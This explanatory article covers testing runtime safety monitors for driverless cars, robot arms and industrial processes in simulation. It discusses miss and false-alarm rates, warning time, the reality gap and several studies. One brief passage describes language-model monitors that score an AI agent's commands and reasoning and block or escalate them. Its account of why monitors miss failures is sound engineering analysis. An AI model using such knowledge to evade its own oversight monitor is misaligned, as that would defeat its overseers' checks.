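# Validating runtime safety monitors in simulation

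## Runtime safety monitors and why they are tested in simulation

A runtime safety monitor watches a system as it operates and raises an alarm when the system appears to be failing or about to fail. The system may be a driverless car, a robot arm, an aircraft's landing software or an AI agent that runs commands on a computer. The alarm triggers a fallback, such as pulling the car over, stopping the arm, breaking off the aircraft's approach or handing control to a person. Such monitors are older than machine learning, but neural networks have made them more necessary. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, point out that a network's performance can drop on unforeseen inputs and that the network is often overconfident when it is wrong.

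Monitors miss failures and raise false alarms, and engineers need to know how often each happens before they rely on one. Most of these error rates come from simulation.

### From signals to an alarm

A monitor takes in some mixture of sensor data (such as camera images, distances and speeds), signals from inside the system (such as the activity of one layer of its neural network), and the actions the system chooses. It turns these into a single score that should rise as failure approaches. When the score passes a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm and the fallback begins.

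Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, describe a monitor called MIND. In their running example, a robot must pick up a black bowl and place it on a plate. A neural network, the policy, turns each camera image and a written instruction into the arm's next movement. At every step, MIND reads the numbers produced by a middle layer of the policy, and a second network splits them into features, most of which are off at any moment. Some features track facts a person can name, such as the gripper being near the bowl. For each named feature, MIND keeps five numbers: whether the feature is on now, how much of the time it has been on over a short, a middle and a long window, and how often it has switched. The score is a weighted sum of all these numbers. Ahmed and colleagues fitted the weights on recordings of successful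 and failed runs.

MIND's threshold is the score at which a small fixed fraction of the successful runs would have set off an alarm. The score must also stay above the threshold for several frames in a row, three in the illustrated example, so that one noisy frame cannot trigger an alarm. In the illustrated failed run, the feature for "gripper about to close" activates early, the feature for "gripper near the bowl" never activates, and the alarm follows. MIND reports which features drove the score but does not provide a fallback.

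*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) sets the threshold another way. It takes the highest score from each calibration run and sets the threshold so that 90% of those values fall below it. A new run that resembles the calibration runs then has roughly a 10% chance of crossing the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

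### The main kinds of monitor

The oldest monitors check explicit rules and limits, such as a minimum distance to an obstacle or a maximum rate of descent. Engineers derive these rules from a hazard analysis. In some cases, software generates the monitor from a formal description of the system. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) lists a tool that did this for an autonomous rover. Similar monitors check whether the system is still inside its operating domain, the conditions for which its designers intended it. These monitors work well when the quantity in the rule can be measured, but nobody can write a simple rule over pixels that detects when a neural network has overlooked the runway.

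Novelty detectors compare the current input with the system's training data and give a high score to anything unfamiliar, such as fog for a network trained in clear weather. But unfamiliar input is only a rough indicator of failure. Dario and colleagues explain that a network may handle a strange image well and fail on an ordinary one, so they separate novelty detection from monitoring for the network's own errors.

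Uncertainty estimates measure signs of doubt in the system's output. The simplest version uses an image classifier's confidence in its answer. A common version in robotics samples several possible actions and measures how widely they scatter. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined FIPER, a robot monitor that combines a scatter measure with a novelty score. Uncertainty estimates miss confident errors because the output shows no sign of doubt.

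Learned failure predictors such as MIND are trained on labelled examples of success and failure. They predict failure itself, which is the right target, but they cannot be trained without examples of it.

For AI agents, the monitor is often another language model. It reads the agent's commands, and sometimes its written reasoning, and returns a suspicion score. If the score is high, the system can block the command or send it to a person for review.

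### Counting the errors

Suppose an engineer runs a robot 1,000 times and 100 of the runs fail. The table below, which uses invented numbers, sorts the runs by the monitor's highest score. For failed runs, it includes only scores that came early enough for the fallback to help.

| Highest score | Failed runs | Failure-free runs |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 10 | 855 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 30 | 36 |
| Above 0.8 | 60 | 9 |
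| Total | 100 | 900 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the monitor gives no timely alarm in 10 of the 100 failures, so its miss rate is 10%. It raises an alarm in 45 of the 900 failure-free runs, so its false alarm rate is 5%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 reduces the false alarm rate to 1% but increases the miss rate to 40%.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarizes the scores without depending on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure-free case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The AUROC for the table is about 0.94, if ties within a band count as half. A high AUROC does not determine how a monitor behaves at the threshold in use. Ahmed and colleagues compared MIND with the same kind of alarm fed by the policy's raw activity, on a policy named π0.5. The AUROCs were nearly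 equal, at 0.991 and 0.988, but MIND raised half as many false alarms.

Warning time is the interval between the alarm and the failure. If the alarm comes at second 4 and the robot drops the bowl at second 6, the warning time is two seconds, which is enough to stop an arm but perhaps too little to wake a driver. Many studies instead report detection time, which runs from the start of the attempt to the first alarm. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) defines it this way, and counts a failure as detected if the detector raises a warning at any step of the failed run, however late. A monitor that raises an alarm at the first step of every run has an excellent detection time but is useless, so an early alarm does not prove much by itself.

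Li and colleagues found a more awkward problem with such scoring. In many robot tests, a successful run stops at the moment of success, while a failed run continues to a time limit. A timer that uses no information about the robot or its task can therefore score well by raising an alarm once a run has lasted longer than successful runs usually do. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, such a timer reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm) of 0.971, compared with 0.712 for FIPER. When the researchers ran 816 new episodes with another policy and changed only the rule for ending a run, the timer's balanced accuracy went from 0.500 to 0.965. The timer lost its advantage on a measure that gives less credit to later alarms. A reported miss rate therefore means little without the rules for which alarms count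 as "in time" and when a run ends.

### Why most alarms are false when failures are rare

Failures make up a tenth of the runs in the table, and at the threshold of 0.5, 90 of the 135 alarms are genuine. In ordinary use, failures are much rarer. Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND Corporation report, *Driving to Safety*, puts the rate for American drivers at 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. Suppose a car crashes this often and has a monitor that gives one verdict per mile. The monitor catches 90% of the crashes and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of the crash-free miles, a far lower rate than in the table. Over 100 million miles, it would catch 171 crashes and raise about 100,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 586 would be genuine.

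In general, if a share p of the cases are failures, the miss rate is m and the false alarm rate is f, the genuine share of the alarms is

p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f].

When p is much smaller than f, almost every alarm is false, even if the monitor misses no failures. Each false alarm causes an unnecessary stop or demands a person's attention. The formula also shows why a tester can fill a test with failures and still measure m and f, because adding more failures of the same kinds changes p, and with it the genuine share, but not m or f.

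### Why reality alone cannot supply the evidence

The same rarity that makes alarms false makes misses hard to count. Kalra and Paddock worked out how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Let R be the probability that a car completes one mile without a failure. The probability of n such miles in a row is Rⁿ, so n failure-free miles establish a reliability of at least R with confidence

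C = 1 − Rⁿ, which gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln R.

Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and any death would increase the distance required. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths over about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Showing that the death rate is 20% below the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take about 11 billion miles.

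The same algebra applies to a monitor, except that failures take the place of miles. Suppose that a monitor meets n failures and misses none. If its true miss rate is m, and the failures are independent, the probability of that clean record is (1 − m)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of m for which this probability is just 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a monitor detects all ten failures in a test, its miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With thirty failures and no misses, the upper bound is 9.5%. To claim a miss rate below 1%, the tester needs n > ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, or 299 failures without a miss. If the monitor misses one, the tester needs 473 failures in total.

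At the human crash rate, 299 crashes take about 157 million miles of driving, or seven years for Kalra and Paddock's fleet. If only fatal crashes count, the distance is around 27 billion miles. Testing a monitor on a safer car takes even more driving because crashes are rarer. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. At those rates, 299 injury crashes would take about 79 million miles for human drivers and about 446 million for Waymo's cars.

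Waymo also shows how much road evidence has grown since 2016. In an update of September 24, 2026, the company announced that its analysis covered more than 270 million driverless miles. That distance is enough to establish an 82% reduction in injury crashes but, by Waymo's own account, still too short for a statistical finding on deaths. Most of its safety analysis pools miles from many software releases, and a new release goes through a separate safety review before it carries passengers. An engineer therefore cannot use the pooled mileage to measure how last week's change to a monitor affected its miss rate.

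Staging the failures would be quicker, but it would mean repeatedly sending a child-sized dummy or another car into the vehicle's path, and many failures are too dangerous to stage at all. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) notes that tests on public roads expose other road users to the failures the tests are meant to find, and that software changes can require new evidence. A simulator can produce 299 failures overnight without endangering anyone, repeat them exactly, and run them again after the next update.

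### The reality gap

However, those 299 failures are simulated, and the 1% limit holds only for failures drawn from the same source. The reality gap is the difference between what happens in a simulation and in the corresponding real situation. It can come from the sensors, the physics or the behaviour of other road users. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two ways it can invalidate a test result.

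A simulator that is less demanding than the real world produces false confidence. If the simulated camera never suffers glare from a low sun, the results won't show the car's failures in glare or the monitor's failure to detect them. A simulator can also be too demanding, or wrong in other ways. If its tyres slip too easily, the car leaves the road in bends that a real car would take safely, and engineers may spend weeks tuning a monitor to catch a fault that exists only in the simulator. Lambertenghi and colleagues call this second error a false alarm, but "spurious failure" is a safer term here because it avoids confusion with the monitor's own false alarms.

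Spurious failures waste effort, but a tester can expose one by trying to reproduce it on the physical machine. False confidence is harder to detect, because a failure that never appeared in the simulator gives the tester nothing to reproduce. Greater realism helps, but Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that a smaller discrepancy between simulation and reality does not by itself show that simulated and physical tests would produce the same verdict.

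How much simulator error matters depends on the claim. The claim that monitor A separates failures from successes better than monitor B might hold even if the simulator is quite inaccurate. Claiming that a threshold will give one false alarm in a thousand miles on the streets of Phoenix, or that a monitor's miss rate is below 1%, requires a much more accurate simulator. Which claims about a monitor can a simulator support?

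## How a monitor is tested in a simulator

The tester chooses scenarios, adds faults or disturbances that should make the system fail in some of them, and runs the system with the monitor on. The simulator records exactly where every object was at every moment, and the tester uses this record to determine the true outcome of each run. The monitor must receive only the signals it would get on the real machine, not this record. The tester then compares the outcomes with the alarms to find the misses and false alarms. These results depend partly on how the tester built the test.

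Several choices during testing can change the miss rate by tens of percentage points, even when the monitor and its scores stay the same.

### SelfOracle and its 72 simulated drives

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) describes a test of a monitor called SelfOracle, and later tests of driving monitors reuse much of it. SelfOracle is a novelty detector built on an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild camera images from normal driving. The network rebuilds unfamiliar scenes poorly, so the monitor's score is the difference between the camera image and the rebuilt one, smoothed over several frames. The researchers fitted a curve to the scores from normal driving and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of the area under the curve, such as 5%, lay above it.

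The test ran in a driving simulator from the online school Udacity. It used three neural networks that had learned to steer from recordings of human driving. Each drove two laps of three tracks under eight conditions: normal weather, a day and night cycle, rain, snow, fog, and the day and night cycle combined with each kind of bad weather. The rain, snow and fog grew heavier and lighter in a 60-second loop. Whenever the car touched anything but the road, the simulator logged a failure, put the car back on the track and let it drive on.

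With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the most sensitive version of SelfOracle caught 405 of 526 failures, a miss rate of 23%. To count false alarms, Stocco and Calzana divided the failure-free driving into windows of about three seconds. SelfOracle raised an alarm in 4.6% of these windows in normal conditions, close to the intended 5%, but in 12% in the altered conditions. Setting the threshold for 1% false alarms raised the miss rate to 44%.

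### Unfamiliar input or actual failure

The extra false alarms came from runs in conditions that were not in the driving networks' training data. Stocco and Calzana counted these alarms as false because the car stayed on the road, but a test of novelty detection would count them as correct.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that testers should always score monitors on the network's errors rather than on novelty. In one of their examples, a network names the objects in small photographs. It gets 93.7% of the original images right and 80.4% of the brightened copies. Suppose a test contains 1,000 original and 1,000 brightened images, and a detector gets a perfect score on novelty by rejecting every brightened image and accepting every original. The network makes 63 errors on the originals and 196 on the brightened images, so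 the detector misses 63 of 259 errors, a miss rate of 24%. It also rejects 804 of the network's 1,741 correct answers, a false alarm rate of 46%.

Guérin and colleagues made this kind of comparison on 54 combinations of image sets and networks. In some, the unfamiliar images showed objects from categories the network had never learned, so it got all of them wrong. Even there, a perfect novelty detector usually missed more than 7% of the errors, because the network also failed on familiar images. The researchers then compared six published monitors and found that their ranking for detecting novelty differed from their ranking for detecting errors. A retrained network may also get different images wrong, so the tester has to measure the miss rate again after retraining, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

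The same weakness appears in simulated driving. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, tested SelfOracle and several uncertainty estimates on 265 failures in the Udacity simulator. Some failures came from bad weather and others from deliberately faulty driving networks in familiar, sunny weather. SelfOracle missed 5% of the failures in extreme weather but 43% of those from the faulty networks. The best uncertainty estimate compared the steering angles of 50 separately trained copies of the driving network and treated disagreement among them as uncertainty. It missed none of the failures in extreme weather and 7% of those from the faulty networks. For each monitor, the researchers reported results at the threshold that worked best on these same failures, so all the figures are probably somewhat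 too good.

### When an alarm counts

To test a monitor against failures, the tester must define when a failure begins. Stocco and Calzana explain that a single steering angle usually can't be called wrong, because several angles may be acceptable and the car can correct a small error. A series of poor angles can take the car off the road, so they used that visible event as the failure. The tester must also decide how long before the event an alarm should come.

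In the invented timeline below, a car leaves the road four times in 80 seconds, and the simulator puts it back each time. The monitor raises one brief alarm before each departure.

| Car leaves the road at | Alarm at | Warning time | If alarms count in the last 3 seconds | If alarms count 4 to 7 seconds before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 18 s | 2 s | Caught | Missed |
| 40 s | 34 s | 6 s | Missed | Caught |
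| 60 s | 59 s | 1 s | Caught | Missed |
| 80 s | 78 s | 2 s | Caught | Missed |
| Miss rate | | | 25% | 75% |

The three-second rule comes from *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026), which labels a frame unsafe if a collision follows within three seconds. The paper takes this interval from research on seat belts that tighten before a crash, and warns that it may not leave enough time to intervene. The other rule approximates SelfOracle's, which reserves about the last four seconds before the departure for the fallback and looks for an alarm in the three seconds before that. A rule that accepted any alarm before the departure would give a miss rate of zero.

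Redefining when a failure begins has a similar effect. The tester could instead count each failure as starting when the wheels cross the lane marking, 1.5 seconds before the car leaves the road. The alarm at 59 seconds would then come too late under the three-second rule, and the miss rate would rise from 25% to 50%.

Early alarms can count against a monitor. Under the three-second rule, the alarm at 34 seconds counts as a false alarm, and the failure counts as missed. In one of Cheng and colleagues' example runs, their monitor raised an alarm about four seconds before the collision, and their rule labels the first of those seconds as safe driving.

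Grewal and colleagues measured how much harder it is to warn of a failure earlier. Averaged over their three sets of failures, the 50-network monitor missed no failures one second ahead, 1% two seconds ahead and 16% three seconds ahead. Earlier work had used fixed windows of 15 frames, but different computers had recorded at different speeds, so Grewal and colleagues set the windows by each recording's frame rate. This correction alone changed the scores of SelfOracle and another older monitor.

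### Recording the fallback or carrying it out

In all these tests, the car kept driving after an alarm. Stocco and Calzana assumed that an alarm would start a recovery, and they did not count further false alarms during that period. Recording alarms without acting on them requires fewer simulated drives, because researchers can test many monitors on the same set. They can also check whether each alarm was justified, because any crash still happens, but they cannot tell whether stopping the car would have prevented it.

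Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that include the system's response:

- safety gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it
- residual hazard = safety with perfect perception − safety with the monitor
- availability cost = work completed without the monitor − work completed with it

For example, suppose a car crashes in 100 of 1,000 simulated runs without a monitor, and the monitor being tested has a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The monitor gives a timely alarm before 90 of the crashes, but the emergency stop prevents only 70 of them. The monitor also causes 45 needless stops, and in four of those another car hits the stopped car from behind. Crashes therefore fall from 100 to 34, a safety gain of 66 per 1,000 runs. Someone who looked only at the miss rate would expect about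 ten crashes to remain. If a car with perfect perception would never crash, the residual hazard is 34 per 1,000 runs. The availability cost is the 45 trips that the car would otherwise have finished.

In a simulator, a tester can run the same scenario with the monitor on and off and compare the results. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a test that runs the fallback as well as the monitor, and injects faulty commands that leave the car physically safe but make its mission impossible to complete. Conventional safety monitors did not detect these faults. A monitor that predicted each command's outcome and rejected the bad commands raised the share of completed missions. This improvement depended on both early detection and an effective fallback.

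### Searching for the failures a monitor misses

Random scenarios reveal a monitor's weaknesses slowly, because many end safely or in crashes the monitor already catches. EvoEye searches for the monitor's mistakes and trains it on them. Cheng and colleagues connected Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, to the CARLA simulator. Apollo received simulated sensor data and made its own perception errors. The researchers used the true positions only to establish what had happened.

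The tests used two scenarios. In the first, six other vehicles cut in, overtake and brake around the car on a highway. In the second, the car crosses an intersection while five vehicles turn or cross its path. Settings such as speeds and starting times vary from run to run. The monitor reads the last ten frames of the objects Apollo perceives, the paths it predicts for them, its planned route and its control commands. It then scores the risk of a collision within the next three seconds.

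EvoEye then improves the monitor in rounds. It picks an earlier run and changes its settings, either slightly or completely. After running the new scenario, it compares the monitor's score at each frame with the true label (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe) and averages the absolute differences. A high average means the monitor performed badly on that run. The search favours settings similar to those of such runs but moves elsewhere once it has explored an area thoroughly. After every ten new runs, EvoEye retrains the monitor on all the data so far. The experiment lasted five rounds.

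The final test had 100 highway runs, 25 of them with collisions, and 177 intersection runs, 92 with collisions. With the threshold set for false alarms in 5% of safe frames, the share of unsafe frames without an alarm fell from 53% to 46% on the highway and from 24% to 22% at the intersection. These gains are modest, and the 7-point gain on the highway is smaller than the 8-point standard deviation in the original monitor's highway result when the researchers trained it three times.

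The gain was larger on the highway collisions that the original monitor had missed under a stricter threshold, where the share of unsafe frames without an alarm fell from 75% to 60%. Almost any retrained monitor would look better on a set chosen for the old one's failures, so the comparison with other ways of choosing new runs is more informative. Retraining on random scenarios lowered the share only to 72%, and using runs from a search for collisions of any kind lowered it to 69%. Searching for the monitor's own mistakes therefore helped, at least for collisions that the same 20 highway settings can produce.

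All these figures are per frame and do not translate directly into rates per run. A highway run in the test had about 550 frames on average, so a 5% false alarm rate means about 28 false alarm frames per safe run. The same rate could come from a monitor that raises a false alarm throughout one safe run in 20 and stays silent in the rest, or from one that raises false alarms in every safe run, which a driver would find unbearable.

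Counting by run also requires choosing how many alarm frames in a row make a warning, and this choice can change which monitor catches more collisions on the same runs. When one frame was enough, SelfOracle caught 97.3% of the highway collisions and the original EvoEye monitor caught 81.3%. When the test required ten in a row, SelfOracle caught 12.0% and the EvoEye monitor caught 34.7%.

### Robot arms that report success after failing

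Some failures involve no crash that a simulator could log. For example, a robot may put a peg beside its socket and report that the job is done. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) asked which sensors could reveal such false successes. Two simulated robot arms either passed a cube from one to the other or inserted a peg. Bedi varied the objects' friction and also shifted and turned them, the cube by up to 1.5 centimetres and 15 degrees and the peg by up to 0.5 centimetres and 5 degrees. A fixed program then moved the arms, and the simulated physics determined whether the attempt worked.

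Each attempt received two labels. The robot's own check used only data from its joints, while the true label came from the object's position in the simulator. For each task, Bedi kept 500 attempts that the robot had reported as successful. Of these, 238 cube transfers and 159 peg insertions had actually failed.

Bedi then trained two detectors, one on the speeds of the arm joints over the whole attempt and the other on the object's position and size in the final camera image. Both give their verdict after the attempt, in time for a retry but not for prevention. On 150 attempts held back from training, the error rates were:

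| Task | Detector | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube transfer | Joint speeds | 3% | 3% |
| Cube transfer | Camera | 1% | 1% |
| Peg insertion | Joint speeds | 35% | 19% |
| Peg insertion | Camera | 6% | 1% |

The camera is clearly better for the peg. The good result for joint speeds on the cube is less trustworthy. Bedi explains that in the first part of the movement, the average feature value was 0.8598 for real successes and 0.8608 for false ones, and the detector could use this difference because the simulated sensors had no noise. On a real robot, sensor noise would hide it. The program that moved the arms also knew the peg's true position and adjusted to it, so some of the information in the joint speeds came from the program. Bedi therefore treats the joint-speed results as an upper limit on what a real robot could achieve.

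### Exact records and invented faults

Bedi's two labels show the main advantage of a simulator. On a real bench, someone would have to inspect every peg, but the simulator gives the exact position where each one ended up. It can also produce many failures. The SelfOracle experiments produced a set of 765 labelled crashes and departures from the road. In *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco and Tonella add that a tester has to run the whole car, because small steering errors may build up to a crash or cancel out, and stored images cannot show which.

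A simulator does not always repeat a run exactly. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports significant variation between CARLA runs with identical starting conditions. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study by Osikowicz and colleagues in which a third of the driving scenarios in CARLA were potentially flaky, meaning that the same test may pass on one run and fail on the next. A crash that disappears when the tester switches the monitor on may have disappeared by chance, so the tester needs several runs with the monitor and several without it. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) suggests combining the results of two simulators and relying more on tests where they agree. This should filter out the quirks of one simulator, but it would not reveal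 a fault that neither simulates.

Every one of these tests assumes that the injected faults resemble real ones. If failures of kind k make up a share wₖ of all failures, and the monitor misses a share mₖ of them, its overall miss rate is

m = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … .

A monitor's overall miss rate depends on the share of failures from each cause, which the tester sets by choosing what to inject. SelfOracle missed 5% of failures caused by extreme weather and 43% of those caused by faulty networks. Its overall miss rate would be about 9% if weather caused nine in ten failures, and about 39% if faulty networks did.

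The individual miss rates can be wrong too, because an injected fault may be easier to detect than a real one. For example, SelfOracle seemed able to predict failures six seconds ahead with little loss of accuracy. Stocco and Calzana advise caution about this result because they had designed the weather to worsen smoothly, and the signs of trouble were often visible long before the car left the road. On a real road, conditions can change suddenly, such as when a car comes out of a tunnel into low sun.

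## How the reality gap changes a monitor's error rates

A tester who injected the right mix of faults could still measure the wrong error rates, because the signals a monitor uses to compute its score also differ between simulation and reality. These differences can shift the scores of failures, of failure-free driving, or of both, while the threshold stays the same.

### Six components of a driving test

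Lambertenghi and colleagues split a driving test into six components: scenario, actors, perception, localization, actuation and control hardware. Each can be virtual or real in a given experiment and affects the data a monitor receives.

"Scenario" here refers only to the road and conditions such as the weather. If every virtual road has fresh lane markings, a novelty detector is never tested on worn paint, and the results omit the false alarms it would raise on an old road. The actors are the other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. If simulated drivers always brake gently and never swerve, a monitor that extrapolates their paths gets more warning time than real traffic would allow, and its measured miss rate is too low.

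Perception covers the sensors and the data they produce. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (Maghsoumi and Fallah, 2026) explains that simulators often assume ideal sensors with perfect timing, whereas real cameras blur and real sensor streams arrive out of sync. Such noise can raise a monitor's score throughout a drive. It can also hide a useful signal, as it would for Bedi's joint-speed detector, which relied partly on a difference in the third decimal place.

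Localization is the car's estimate of its own position and motion. A simulator can supply the exact current position, but a real estimate drifts and arrives late. At 20 metres per second, an estimate that is 50 milliseconds old puts the car a metre behind its true position. A monitor that checks the distance to a stop line would then react a metre late, and drift could make it raise a false alarm.

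Actuation means the steering, brakes and throttle, and how the vehicle responds to them. Maghsoumi and Fallah point to simplified tyre models and constant friction, which matter little in town but can produce large errors near the limit of grip. These errors change both which runs fail and how much warning is enough. If the real brakes take 0.3 seconds longer to act than the simulated ones, some alarms that counted as timely in simulation are too late on the road.

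The last component, control hardware, includes the onboard computers and the driving software they run. A simulator may wait for the software to finish each calculation, but on a real car several programs share a processor, and the delay varies from one cycle to the next. A monitor that needs three high scores in a row takes longer to raise an alarm if the computer drops a frame. The average delay hides the slow cycles, so Maghsoumi and Fallah recommend reporting the slowest ones too. They also argue that errors in tyres, position and timing can together destabilize a racing car even if each looks acceptable alone. Ordinary driving leaves more margin, but an emergency stop on a wet road uses up much of it.

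### What studies of the gap have measured

Research on the reality gap in tests of automated driving provides little direct evidence about the error rates of runtime monitors. Lambertenghi and colleagues began with 4,195 publications and classified 235 studies that measure or reduce the gap, and runtime monitors are not among their ten categories of tested system. Of the 235 studies, 179 (76%) try to reduce the gap. 84 studies address only perception, and 51 address only the scenario. None focuses on localization, although seven examine position estimates.

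The studies also tend to use only one type of metric. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish four types: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies used at least two of these, nine used at least three, and three used all four. A study that compares only images can show that the simulated and real images match, but not that the car would brake in the same place.

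Using several kinds of metric doesn't establish that a simulated test's verdict is correct either. A difference in the sensor data makes the verdict wrong only if it changes the car's behaviour and that change alters the outcome, and each step needs its own evidence. Better images may leave the driving unchanged, while a small timing error can turn a pass into a failure when the car brakes at the last possible moment. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore extend their warning about realism to tests that include physical equipment: only matched runs in simulation and reality can show whether the verdicts agree.

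### Why monitors are especially exposed

A driving network may steer correctly on both a rendered and a real image of the same bend, but the difference between the images can still affect a monitor that scores the images themselves.

Novelty detectors are the clearest case. Rendered and real images differ in texture, noise and lighting, and a detector may react to exactly that. What the tester sees depends on where the detector's training images came from:

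- A detector trained on real images may find every simulated image strange. It then raises false alarms throughout the simulated test and appears to miss almost no failures, since it was already raising an alarm when each one began.
- A detector trained on rendered images and tested in the same simulator may look excellent, then raise false alarms as soon as it receives images from a real camera.

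In the second case, the problem is not visible in the simulated results. As with SelfOracle in bad weather, many of these alarms would be triggered by conditions that are new but do not lead to failure. Lin and Lee (2025), in *Monitor and Recover*, warn that needless alarms can do harm, citing medical monitors, where too many alarms led staff to stop responding and endangered patients. They prefer monitors that predict violations of a safety requirement, but add that such a monitor must keep working under the shift.

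The reality gap can affect monitors that read a network's internal activity even when the simulator's images look realistic. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that synthetic and real inputs can look alike but produce different activity inside a network. A monitor such as MIND, which scores features from a middle layer, could therefore receive different signals from two images that a person can barely tell apart.

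### What a shift in the scores does

An invented example shows how these differences affect the error rates. In simulation, a monitor's scores on failure-free cases follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its scores on failures have mean 3 and standard deviation 1. The tester sets the threshold at 2.326, which 1% of the failure-free scores exceed.

Write μ₀ and σ₀ for the mean and standard deviation of the failure-free scores, μ₁ and σ₁ for those of the failures, t for the threshold, and Φ(z) for the share of a standard Gaussian that lies below z. Then

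- false alarm rate = 1 − Φ((t − μ₀)/σ₀)
- miss rate = Φ((t − μ₁)/σ₁)
- AUROC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀)/√(σ₀² + σ₁²)).

The table compares the simulation with three possible realities. The last row shows the miss rate if the tester uses real failure-free data to reset the threshold so that the false alarm rate is 1% again.

| | Simulation | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure-free scores: mean, standard deviation | 0, 1 | 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 1.2 | 0, 1 |
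| Failure scores: mean, standard deviation | 3, 1 | 3.5, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| False alarm rate at 2.326 | 1% | 3.4% | 6.4% | 1% |
| Miss rate at 2.326 | 25% | 12% | 63% | 63% |
| Miss rate after resetting the threshold | 25% | 25% | 90% | 63% |

In case A, noise from the real camera raises every score by 0.5. The monitor still separates failures from failure-free cases as well as before, but the old threshold gives more than three times as many false alarms and half as many misses. Raising the threshold by 0.5 restores both rates.

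Case B is worse. Real driving is more varied than simulated driving, which spreads out the failure-free scores, and real failures are less conspicuous than the injected ones. Resetting the threshold corrects the false alarm rate but raises the miss rate from 63% to 90%, because the failure and failure-free scores now overlap much more.

In case C, the simulator reproduces failure-free driving perfectly, but its failures are easier to detect than real ones. A tester who checks the monitor on hours of uneventful real driving finds the expected false-alarm rate of 1%. Because those hours contain no failures, the tester can't measure the miss rate, which has risen from 25% in simulation to 63% in real driving.

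The monitor's ability to separate the two groups, its threshold and its two error rates can therefore each transfer from simulation to reality even if the others do not. A tester who has confirmed one of them in reality still has to check the rest.

### Which monitor is better, and by how much

The ranking of several monitors in simulation also may or may not hold in reality. Maghsoumi and Fallah describe "performance flips" in racing, in which the controller that ranks first in simulation does worse than its rivals on a real car. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compares 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on recordings from a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium. Blakely altered the data from both in the same ways, for instance by making a sensor drift, and scaled each alteration to the instrument's normal range. Each detector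 was trained on normal data from the process it would monitor, and its threshold allowed false alarms on at most 0.1% of that process's normal samples.

Detection rates carried over very unevenly from the simulator to the real loop, even with a separate threshold for each. At the second of four severity levels, the best neural detector caught every sample altered by sensor drift in the simulator but only 10% on the real loop. For an artificial oscillation in the flow, the best of the older statistical methods fell from 100% to 6%. As a group, the older methods still caught every altered sample on the real loop for five of the seven disturbances that both processes shared.

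The detectors' ranking held up somewhat better. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.54 across all severities, and about 22% of the pairs of detectors swapped places. Blakely claims only a positive association, since its statistical significance depended on how the results were combined. The real process was also not the one simulated, so the experiment cannot show how much of the loss came from simulation. It does suggest that simulation ranks monitors more reliably than it estimates their detection rates.

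### Small rates at high frame rates

Blakely's detectors could give a verdict every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day, so a false alarm rate of 0.1% meant about three false alarms a day. A monitor on a walking robot may give 50 verdicts a second, or 180,000 an hour. The same 0.1% rate would then mean 180 false alarms an hour, and even one false alarm per 100,000 verdicts would mean about 1.8 an hour. False alarms often come in bursts, so the robot might stop less often than these figures suggest, but a monitor this fast still needs a very strict threshold.

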